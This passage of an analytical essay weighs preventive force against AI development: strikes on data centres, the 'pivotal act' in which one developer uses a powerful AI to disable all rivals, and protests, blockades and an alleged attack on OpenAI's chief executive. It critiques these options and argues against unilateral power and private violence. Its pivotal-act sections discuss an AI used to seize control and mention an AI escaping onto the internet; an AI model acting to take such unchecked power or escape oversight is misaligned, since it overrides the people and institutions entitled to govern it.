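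The attacker also has to show that the strike would probably lead to a better rule. British captains who burned slave ships were enforcing a ban that Britain had already accepted for itself. If the United States bombed a Chinese data centre while its own companies kept training models, it would set the precedent that strong countries may destroy their rivals' technology. Buchanan had a similar worry about NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999, which the Security Council had not authorised. He thought that a custom letting an alliance intervene whenever it saw fit would be too easy to abuse, and that a treaty with clear rules was a more promising route to reform.

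Buchanan and Robert Keohane later proposed such rules in *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004). A state would present its evidence to the Security Council before attacking and accept an impartial review afterwards, with penalties if its case proved false. If the Council refused to act, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies. The draft AI treaty provides only the later review, by a council on which the attacker may have a veto. It could add a hearing before any strike that isn't an emergency, and bar the attacker from voting on whether it had done wrong. A coalition of democracies would be a poor judge of a strike on China, since its leading member would be China's main competitor. Countries that have no frontier AI of their own, and would be endangered by both the AI project and the war, would be better judges.

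## One developer stopping all others: the "pivotal act"

Airstrikes and sabotage need a government willing to order them, but some AI researchers have argued that governments will not act in time. They propose a "pivotal act", in which the first developer with a sufficiently powerful and controllable AI uses it to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous one. One company would then be deciding for the whole world without a vote or a treaty.

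### Where the idea comes from

In *Pivotal act*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, Yudkowsky defined the term as an act that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The definition is narrow to stop people from presenting ordinary research as vital. Curing cancer does not qualify, because AI would be just as dangerous afterwards. The entry compares AI development to dealing cards until an ace appears, where a red ace is a good superintelligence and a black ace is a fatal one. Changing the remaining aces from 10 per cent red to 90 per cent would be pivotal, while improving the odds of a red ace from 50 to 51 per cent would be welcome but not pivotal.

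A pivotal act need not involve force. One of Arbital's examples is making some people far more intelligent than anyone now alive. Another is an AI that prevents all hostile superintelligences from arising, ideally for a limited time and with "only acceptable amounts of collateral damage". According to *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, most people picked up the term from context and never read the definition. They usually have the forcible kind in mind.

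Yudkowsky explained in 2022 why he thought force might be necessary. Because chips are widely available and methods keep improving, he expected that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. He thought any AI powerful enough to stop them would itself be dangerous. His usual example was an AI that destroyed all the world's AI chips. He said he did not advocate this. He used it to show how much power such an act would need, because he thought every real candidate was politically unacceptable.

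### The argument, premise by premise

The case for a pivotal act needs five premises:

1. Many actors will soon be able to build an AI that could kill everyone.
2. Laws and treaties will not stop all of them in time.
3. A developer with a powerful, controllable AI could stop them.
4. If that developer does nothing, one of the others will cause a catastrophe.
5. A developer may use force on people who have not agreed to it in order to prevent such a catastrophe.

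Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, had heard a version of this argument from dozens of people. The version he sets out in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (Critch, 2022) has no premise about the right to use force, although that premise needs the most defence.

The spread of dangerous AI looks more likely than it did in 2022. Several companies are now close together at the frontier, and American developers are rarely more than a year ahead of Chinese ones. If the computing needed to train a given system keeps falling by two-thirds a year, one that costs $1 billion today would cost about $4 million in five years.

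But this makes it less likely that one developer could stop all the others. Rivals a few months behind would have AI nearly as capable, and could use it to defend themselves. A short lead might become overwhelming if AI began to improve itself very quickly, though the rivals' AI would be improving too.

Stopping everyone once would not be enough either. In the online discussion of *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, one participant pointed out that somebody would have to stop people from making new chips and keep society from collapsing. The developer would have to become the government, take over existing governments or win them over. If so, acting alone may be no easier than persuading governments.

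The developer would also have to be right that it controlled its AI, and it could not test this by trial and error. After July's break-in at Hugging Face, no developer can take that control for granted. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that he would accept an AI that performed a pivotal task with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing over a billion people. That is consistent if extinction is otherwise almost certain. But if a failed act would kill everyone, a 50 per cent chance of failure is worth taking only if the risk from not acting is above 50 per cent, and many people who worry about AI put that risk far lower.

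It is harder to say whether institutions will fail. Neither the EU's new powers nor the White House Accord would stop a determined developer. In the comments on *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (Soares, 2022), one participant thought most hopes for governance depended on something like fifty years of trial and error, when the world might have one year or five. Another replied that arms control can move faster. Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons in 1968 and countries signed it in 1972, while New START took about two years. But the biological weapons treaty had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme after signing it. A quick treaty on AI would therefore help only if it included a way to detect violations.

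Yudkowsky, the idea's best-known supporter, has himself turned to governments with his call for a moratorium.

Critch accepts that unsafe AI could cause extinction if the world lets every project continue, but he denies that the leading developer must choose between force and doing nothing. He argues that long before the developer could stop everyone else, it would have surprising abilities that it could show to influential outsiders, who could then help regulate the technology. The official response to the summer's break-ins gives this argument some support, even if the resulting measures prove too weak.

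### How the plan itself does harm

Critch mainly objects to developers planning such an act, whether or not they carry it out. A company that plans to shut down all its rivals has to hire people who will tolerate hostility to the rest of the world. Other institutions will not want to work with them. As the company grows, employees who question the plan will look disloyal. Once the company has a powerful AI, its staff will feel pressure to use it before somebody stops them.

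Rivals will hear of the plan when employees change jobs. Fearing for their property, and perhaps their lives, the rivals will take more risks to build powerful AI first. A government that learned of the plan might sabotage the company. Even the chief executive would have reason to worry. Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) suggests that employees willing to override everyone else's rights for the greater good might one day leave with a copy of the AI and use it against their employer.

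These objections concern consequences, so somebody who expects near-certain extinction could accept them all and still want the plan. One reader of Critch's first essay thought its opponents were more pessimistic about institutions, rather than reasoning badly. As the reader put it, "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan," and telling these opponents that the job belongs to the United Nations is useless if the United Nations will not do it.

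### Many actors in place of one

Critch agrees that humanity should have some way to disable hardware in an emergency, such as an AI escaping onto the internet, but he objects to AI developers building and controlling it. He prefers what he calls a pivotal process, in which several states and companies each put part of a protective system in place. The change would happen gradually and alarm fewer people.

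Yudkowsky answered in the comments that this sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would run the system, how it would monitor every computer, and what violence countries would face if they refused to submit. Another participant asked what would happen if the suspected AI were in China or Russia.

Yudkowsky is right that a coercive system remains coercive when many institutions run it, but requiring several of them to agree guards against mistakes. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) mentions the "unilateralist's curse", in which several actors share a goal but judge the evidence differently. The more actors there are, the more likely it is that at least one will act, even if acting is unwise.

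Suppose each of five developers has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it must stop the others. If their errors are independent and any of them can act alone, the chance of a needless intervention is 41 per cent. If three of the five have to agree, it is under 1 per cent. Requiring agreement need not cause much delay in a real emergency. If each developer had an 80 per cent chance of recognising the emergency, at least three would do so 94 per cent of the time. Real developers read the same research and share some of the same biases, so the protection would be weaker, but still considerable.

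### Whether a promise to hand back power is credible

Nate Soares expects that a small group will probably have to carry out a pivotal act, because no competent worldwide effort exists and the task falls to whoever can do it. But he thinks the group is morally obliged not to decide how the future goes, and he asks readers to imagine that the Romans had fixed their morals permanently. He thinks the group should end the immediate danger and then leave that decision to some process that allows for moral progress.

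Soares is optimistic that people would do this. He says the serious alignment researchers he knows are trying to avoid imposing their own values, and he thinks anyone sane and competent enough to succeed would probably feel the same. Even if he is right about the researchers, they may not be in charge. A company's executives and investors would have their own ideas about how to use the world's most powerful technology, and people can change their minds once they have power.

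In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on 24 hours' notice. Bob has power over Andrea, but she gave it to him and can take it back. The developer, by contrast, would have power that nobody had given it, and that nobody could demand back after a successful pivotal act.

For about three hundred years, Roman dictators gave up their emergency powers within roughly six months, while the city's magistrates, senate and citizen army still functioned. Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC, after his own army had defeated his opponents. A developer that had disabled every rival would be closer to Caesar's position. It would also decide when the danger had passed, and it could always find a reason to wait, since letting others build AI again would restart the race.

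The developer could make its promise credible by giving outsiders control beforehand, though it would then no longer be acting alone. For example, several governments could hold a veto over what the AI does, and the AI's authority could expire on a fixed date unless they renewed it.

### When extreme preventive power might be justified

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is the most developed argument for powers on this scale. He compares inventions to balls that people draw from an urn and cannot put back. Most have been good or mixed, but one might be a "black ball" that destroys the civilisation that draws it. Suppose anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have kept the method secret for long, and a few people would have used it.

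The hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom uses this term for a world in which states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary widely, with a few willing to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Devastation means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

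If the hypothesis is true, safety could require constant surveillance of everyone and a global authority that can overrule any state. Bostrom adds that, as far as the hypothesis goes, a dominant superpower that could impose its will in an emergency would be enough. This comes close to endorsing a pivotal act by a state rather than a developer. But he regards the hypothesis as an open question, and claims only that it gives a *pro tanto* reason for such powers, one that other considerations may outweigh. He warns that even an unused system of total surveillance would be "turnkey totalitarianism", ready for any ruler who wanted it.

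The case for extreme power does not fit current AI very well. Bostrom's surveillance is meant to suppress acts that almost everybody strongly condemns, such as destroying a city, whereas many people want better AI. He also accepts that restricting materials can work well against some threats, and advanced chips still come from very few factories. The case would be stronger if anyone could build a superintelligence at home. Bostrom thinks a system of control may have to exist before the danger is plain, because it takes years to build. That is a good reason to design safeguards early, such as his suggestion that several independent parties approve each use of the system.

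### Unchecked power as a wrong in itself

Most of the objections so far have been that a developer might make a mistake or abuse its power. Republican philosophers (unrelated to the American party) think its power would be wrong even if it did neither. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, defines freedom as not being subject to another's will, "even a benevolent other". If a doorkeeper can shut a door on you whenever he likes, you pass through only because he lets you, even if he never shuts it. A slave with a kind master is unfree for the same reason.

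Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this to superintelligence. Sparrow argues that even if a superintelligent AI cared about people, which is what researchers mostly try to ensure, people would be like pets with a kind owner. On this view, people are free only if they can check the power held over them, if necessary by overthrowing whoever holds it, and nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. A pivotal act could leave people under the power of both the AI and the company that directs it.

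Luck (2024, *Freedom, AI and God*) responds that the same reasoning would give us grounds to hope that God does not exist, since a perfectly good God would also have power that nobody could check. Anyone who would welcome such a God must think that some domination is acceptable. The comparison may help justify giving such power to a flawless AI, but it does little to justify giving it to a company, whose directors are neither all-knowing nor perfectly good.

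Domination is usually less bad than death, so the republican objection does not rule out a pivotal act that was the only way to prevent extinction. It does imply that the act would wrong people even if it went well, and that any workable alternative with more checks would be better. Republicans also have reason to object to the present situation, because a developer that can expose everyone to a risk of extinction already has a power over people that they cannot control. Those people are entitled to have somebody stop the developer.

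### A company and an elected government

Suppose either a company or an elected government could use an AI to shut down a reckless laboratory. The immediate result would be the same, but people would have very different ways to control what happened next.

Pettit proposes a "tough-luck test" for governments. Some people will dislike any law, but if all citizens share equally in controlling the lawmakers, those people can put it down to bad luck rather than the will of someone hostile or indifferent to them. Equal control requires limits on officials' powers, ways to challenge their decisions in court and in public, and elections to remove them. The owners of the laboratory could sue the government, and voters could vote it out of office. They would have no such control over a company strong enough to disable its rivals, and a lawsuit would work only if the company chose to obey the judge.

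An elected government can still fail the test, for instance by acting in secret or ignoring the courts. Its authority is also much weaker abroad. Republican philosophers have long argued that colonists are unfree even if their rulers mostly leave them alone, because they have no say in what the rulers do next. If the American government disabled every AI laboratory in the world, people in India or Brazil would be in much the same position as those colonists, and an American election would not change that. It would make fairly little difference to them whether the government or the company had done it.

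A company that found it could stop all other developers should therefore tell more than one government and let outsiders confirm it. Telling only its own government could give one country's leaders the same unchecked power. If an AI were already spreading and would do irreparable harm within hours, the company could justifiably help stop that system without waiting for permission, as a bystander may stop a runaway lorry, but this would not entitle it to decide who may build AI afterwards.

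## Protest, civil disobedience and violence against AI companies

Most people who fear superintelligence don't run a government or an AI company, but they can vote, march and write to their representatives. Some of them think this is too slow. In 2025 and 2026, a few broke the law to obstruct AI companies, and prosecutors say one man tried to kill OpenAI's chief executive.

### What has happened since 2025

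Most of the protests have been lawful. In July 2026, hundreds of people marched from OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Hunter, 2026, *Photos*). In October, protesters across the country called for a freeze on rapid AI development and asked Congress for better rules (KQED, 2026, *Freeze AI Now*). On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, AI researchers and local people protested at its headquarters (Katsuyama, 2026, *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*).

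A hunger strike can also be lawful, and it endangers only the person who stops eating. In 2025 Guido Reichstadter, an activist with the group Stop AI, fasted outside Anthropic's offices to demand that Amodei meet him and call for an end to AI development. He gave up after 30 days without a response, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026).

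Stop AI also blockades offices. On 22 February 2025, its members chained and locked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat in front of it. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business* (2026) reports that police offered to let them continue protesting on the public pavement a few feet away. The protesters refused, so officers cited them and cut the chain. In June 2026, a jury convicted one of them, retired teacher Wynd Kaufmyn, of trespassing, interfering with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse.

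She was sentenced to 14 days less time served, leaving about a week in jail, according to Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026). Human Rights Research Center's *AI Safety Protester Jailed* objects to jailing a nonviolent protester. The sentence was mild compared with the maximum of a year, but a fine would probably have protected OpenAI's entrance just as well.

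On 10 April 2026 a 20-year-old man from Texas allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, then went to OpenAI's headquarters and said he had come to burn it down and kill anyone inside. Prosecutors say he also carried a document urging others to kill AI executives (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). Nobody was hurt (OPB, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*, 2026).

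The man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's San Francisco home has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. His lawyers called the attack "a property crime at best," according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026), and later said he had been suffering from acute psychosis. In July a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

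The protest groups reject violence. Reichstadter said outside a courthouse that he would do "whatever it nonviolently takes" (Levy, 2025). In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its offices after threats that the authorities linked to one of Stop AI's founders (Particle's *OpenAI Protest Leader Jailed as Stop AI Trial Delayed in San Francisco*). Stop AI said it had expelled him and alerted the police. He then disappeared, and members say they have not seen him since.

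### Breaking the law as an appeal to the public

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls defined civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of the law, usually meant to change a law or policy. By acting openly and accepting the penalty, protesters show that they respect the legal system as a whole and are appealing to the majority's sense of justice, not trying to frighten anyone.

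The blockade mostly fits this definition. Stop AI's members acted openly, injured nobody and stayed until the police came. Kaufmyn told Gazetteer SF that she was "willing to accept the consequences". She had no objection to the law against trespassing, but Rawls allows protesters to break a law they don't object to, since there may be no way to disobey the policy they oppose.

Rawls also set conditions for when civil disobedience is justified in a reasonably just democracy. The injustice must be serious and clear, and ordinary political appeals must have failed. Protesters must also accept that others with an equally good case may disobey too, and the groups must limit their disobedience if all of them acting together would endanger the legal system.

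Exposing everyone to a risk of death without their agreement could be a serious injustice, but it is harder to call it a clear one. Rawls was thinking of wrongs such as denying a minority the vote, which people can recognise without predicting anything. Whether OpenAI's work wrongs the public depends on how dangerous it is, and well-informed people disagree about that.

In February 2025 the protesters could fairly say that ordinary politics was failing. Five months earlier, California's governor had vetoed a bill that would have required safety precautions for the largest models, and Congress had passed nothing comparable. By the end of 2026 Congress had several bills before it, and voters had just replaced the majority in both houses. The case for a blockade is therefore weaker in this respect, even though AI has become more dangerous.

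Chaining the door shut is also hard to defend. Rawls warned that interfering with other people's liberties obscures the appeal that civil disobedience is supposed to make, and a locked door can trap people in a fire. The protesters could have made the same appeal by sitting in front of an unlocked door.

### Candice Delmas on uncivil disobedience

The philosopher Candice Delmas thinks Rawls's followers have overemphasized civility. In *A Duty to Resist* (2018), she defends some resistance that is secret, offensive or meant to escape punishment. People who hid fugitive slaves in the United States, for example, were not making a public appeal, and turning themselves in would not have helped anyone.

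Delmas starts from the usual reasons for obeying the law, which are that people should support just institutions, do their fair share and help others in danger. She argues that the same duties can require people to break the law when it protects an injustice or stops them from rescuing someone.

Her theory could justify an AI company employee secretly giving a regulator proof that the company hid a dangerous test result. Rawls's definition doesn't cover this leak, because the employee acts in secret and hopes not to be caught. But the leak might do more good than a blockade, since the public can't judge a risk that a company conceals.

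Delmas's view gives less support to the blockade itself. A duty to rescue people justifies breaking the law only if doing so helps to rescue them, and locking an office for a few hours hardly helps. Her view does not support the attack on Altman's home, because she requires even uncivil protesters to respect other people's basic interests, including their lives and physical safety.

### The legal defence of necessity

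Kaufmyn said before her trial that her lawyer would argue necessity, a defence that excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm. Another activist had claimed a "right of necessity" to block OpenAI's doors (KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*). The defence team wanted Altman to testify about the danger, and an investigator handed him a subpoena on stage (Quartz's *Sam Altman got served with a subpoena onstage at a live event*). A court quashed the subpoena in December 2025.

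The details of the defence vary, but courts generally ask whether the harm was imminent, whether the defendant had a legal alternative, and whether the crime could be expected to prevent the harm. A hiker who breaks into a cabin to survive a blizzard meets all three conditions.

**Imminent harm.** Hardly anyone expected superintelligence within days of the blockade. Activists can reply, as supporters of preventive airstrikes do, that the last chance to prevent a disaster may come long before it happens. But if a distant danger were enough to excuse a crime, people could cite almost any forecast as a defense.

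**No legal alternative.** The police offered the protesters a legal alternative a few feet away. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), a federal appeals court held that the defence is never available to people who break one law to protest about something else, partly because they can always petition Congress. That rule is too strict, since a petition is no use if the harm will come before Congress can act. But other legal routes have opened since the blockade. The California Attorney General has asked a court to restrain OpenAI because of July's attack on Hugging Face (*Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*). Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other groups are seeking an order against five leading developers (*Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026).

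The **causal link** is the blockade's weakest point. It took place on a Saturday, and locking an office does not stop computers in a data centre elsewhere. Climate protesters can make a better argument, because every tonne of coal left unburned reduces the harm slightly, whereas a short interruption at one AI company may make no difference to whether a catastrophe happens. In 2008 an English jury acquitted six Greenpeace activists who had damaged a coal-fired power station, after they argued under a related defence that they were protecting property from climate change.

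Stop AI's members say that their blockades work by attracting attention. That may be true, although Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet that responded to the group's email about Kaufmyn's trial by attending its press conference. But attention prevents harm only if it persuades voters and officials to act, and people can try to persuade them legally. The blockades are therefore easier to defend as the kind of public appeal Rawls described than as an emergency rescue.

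### Yudkowsky's answer to the case for violence

At the same press conference, the AI researcher David Krueger said that AI companies "have put a gun to all of our heads" and urged people to take nonviolent action. But people are normally allowed to use violence against someone who is holding a gun to their head, so it isn't obvious why someone who believes that AI will probably kill everyone should limit themselves to nonviolent protest, such as sitting in front of a door.

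After the attack on Altman's home, Yudkowsky (2026) argued in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* against private violence, mainly because he thinks it would not work. He does want states to enforce a worldwide ban, by force if necessary.

Yudkowsky argues that a ban has to apply everywhere, because a superintelligence built in Iceland could kill people in San Francisco. If Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, tried to close the company, Google would replace him. If one company collapsed, others would buy the chips it would have used. If a researcher died before making a discovery, somebody else would make it a few months later. Yudkowsky compares an attacker to a parent who kills puppies because their child has cancer. Killing puppies does not cure cancer, however sure the parent is of the diagnosis.

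Yudkowsky also distinguishes the threat of force behind laws from private violence. In a well-run state, people can learn what the law forbids and avoid punishment by obeying it, whereas private violence can come from anyone, for reasons the victim could not have known. He wants Altman to face the same law against building superintelligence as everyone else, and to have nothing else to fear.

Some people who replied online thought he had overstated the first point. One argued that closing a leading laboratory could give people several more months to pass laws or improve safety. Yudkowsky himself concedes that shutting down part of the industry would give slightly more time. But extra time helps only if people use it well, and an attack makes that harder by turning the public and politicians against the people asking for a ban. A few weeks' delay would not make up for losing a treaty that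 might have lasted decades.

### Evidence that violence fails

Yudkowsky says that nonviolent movements succeed more often, especially in countries with working police. The best-known figures come from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), in which Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. About 53 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, and 26 per cent of the violent ones. Most of the campaigns tried to overthrow a government or end an occupation, so they are an imperfect guide to campaigns to regulate an industry.

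Laboratory experiments test more directly how violence affects support for a cause. In a 2021 meta-analysis, Orazani and colleagues combined studies in which people read about violent or nonviolent protests and then rated the cause. Nonviolent protest raised support by a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to move an average person to about the 60th percentile. The estimated effect of violent protest was −0.04 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.19 to 0.12, so it may have had no effect. These results suggest that a movement that uses violence misses out on support it could have gained peacefully, though they don't show that violence always backfires.

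A commenter who had reviewed the research estimated an 80 per cent chance that violent protests don't work and a 90 per cent chance that peaceful ones do. Others objected that successful movements hide their violent past and that journals may be reluctant to publish evidence in favour of violence. One pointed to the killing of the health insurance executive Brian Thompson in 2024, which drew attention to his industry's practices and won some public sympathy for the suspect. But public attention does not amount to legislation, and the AI industry's practices were already receiving plenty of attention.

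### Parliament against Charles I

The strongest objection came from a commenter who agreed that predictable force is better than unpredictable force but denied that only states can provide it. The commenter argued that in the English Civil War, Parliament's use of force against Charles I was legitimate because Parliament followed rules that the king was breaking. A government can also use force unpredictably. Another commenter, who lives in Russia, described laws written so that everybody breaks them and officials can punish whomever they like.

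These examples show that being a state is neither necessary nor sufficient for using force legitimately. Yudkowsky partly allows for this by limiting his claim about predictable force to states that function well. But Parliament is a poor precedent for a private attacker. It was an established assembly that could claim to represent at least part of the country, and Charles had ruled without it for eleven years, which left its members no lawful way to restrain him. Somebody who attacks an AI executive represents nobody and could still seek regulation through Congress.

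Parliament did not follow the rules for long either. In December 1648 the army expelled the members who wanted to negotiate with the king. The remaining members set up a court to try him, and he was beheaded in January 1649. Four years later Oliver Cromwell used soldiers to dismiss them too. Even a representative body that takes up arms for good reasons can lose control to whoever commands the troops.

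### If the law never acts

Another commenter asked, "And when the Law refuses to act?", pointing to the technology industry's money and influence. One reply was that, in Yudkowsky's view, the result is extinction. Another was that private fighters would have to defeat the American and Chinese armed forces, which would be much harder than winning a vote.

Both replies may be correct, but they offer little to someone who thinks the vote is already lost. That belief may be premature, because a legislature that has not acted may still do so, and in the United States the politics of AI changed greatly within a few months of the summer's break-ins. People who give up on the law are predicting that no future election, accident or treaty will change enough, and they are doing so while frightened and angry.

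Even if the legislature has declined to act, people have options other than violence. Employees can refuse to build a system, leave the company or reveal what they know, and protesters can commit civil disobedience on a much larger scale than a few people at one door. If all of this fails too, individuals still don't gain the authority that the legislature declined to use.

### Would the answer hold if violence worked?

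Yudkowsky's main argument depends on facts about the industry. If only one company could build superintelligence, and it could not continue without one particular scientist, Yudkowsky's point about replacements would no longer apply. The unpredictability of private violence would still count against an attack, but it would matter little to someone comparing it with human extinction.

According to a commenter, when people asked Yudkowsky whether he meant that terrorism would be worthwhile if it were practical, he denied it and referred them to his 2008 essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. He argues there that humans evolved to deceive themselves about power, so someone who concludes that a terrible act would serve the greater good is probably mistaken and should keep to firm rules even when breaking them seems likely to help. This is a better answer than calling terrorism impractical,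 because it also applies to an attacker who expects to succeed. Other reasons to reject violence do not depend on his view of human psychology.

**The rights of the people attacked.** The philosopher Jeff McMahan holds that someone can lose their right not to be harmed in self-defence if they are morally responsible for a wrongful threat and harming them is necessary to stop it. An executive who knowingly endangers the public bears some responsibility. But thousands of other people contribute to the same danger, many while sincerely trying to reduce it, and there are still less harmful ways to stop it. A fire could also harm the executive's family, guards and neighbours, who have done nothing to lose their rights.

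Private judgement is an unreliable basis for violence. Courts hear both sides before they punish anyone, and legislatures have to defend their decisions in public, but a person who attacks a company has usually consulted nobody who disagrees. The unilateralist's curse is also far stronger among 10,000 frightened people than among five developers. If each of the 10,000 had only a one in 1,000 chance of wrongly deciding that violence was necessary, and their mistakes were independent, at least one of them would almost certainly make that mistake. The people most likely to act may also be the least able to judge. If the lawyers for the man accused of attacking Altman's home are right about his psychosis, a rule that permitted violence by anyone sincerely convinced of the danger would have applied to him.

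Anyone who claims that a sincere belief gives them the right to use violence has to grant that right to others who are equally sincere. In 1994 an American who believed that abortion was mass murder shot and killed a doctor and the doctor's escort outside a clinic. Somebody who accepts Bostrom's comparison with surgery could believe that each year of delay in building superintelligence leads to tens of millions of deaths, and could use the same rule to justify attacking people who campaign for a pause. Even a tiny share of the people on either side could amount to many attackers. Going by September's Quinnipiac poll, nearly 200 million American adults are at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. If one in a million turned to violence, that would be nearly 200 people.

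This last reason becomes stronger if violence works. One commenter observed that violent uprisings favour whoever is best at violence. If a few attacks persuaded companies to stop, everyone with a strong opinion about AI would learn that attacks work, and policy would depend on who was most frightening. Companies would also hide and guard their work, making it harder to inspect.

None of these reasons is absolute. A guard would be justified in using force to stop a colleague from releasing a system that would certainly kill everyone within the hour. But attacking an AI company's staff or offices today would not end an immediate danger that any observer could see, even if it slowed the company down.

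Some accelerationists, who support faster AI, say that warning people about extinction incites violence. Yudkowsky replies that leaders should ask their followers to stay peaceful, and already do, but that nobody should have to keep quiet about a danger because a disturbed person might react badly. He is right, but as one commenter pointed out, people become uneasy when they hear a long argument that terrorism would fail instead of a plain statement that it is wrong. Campaigners can avoid this by saying first that violence is wrong. This also matters because a follower who has heard only that violence is useless may look for a case where it would work.
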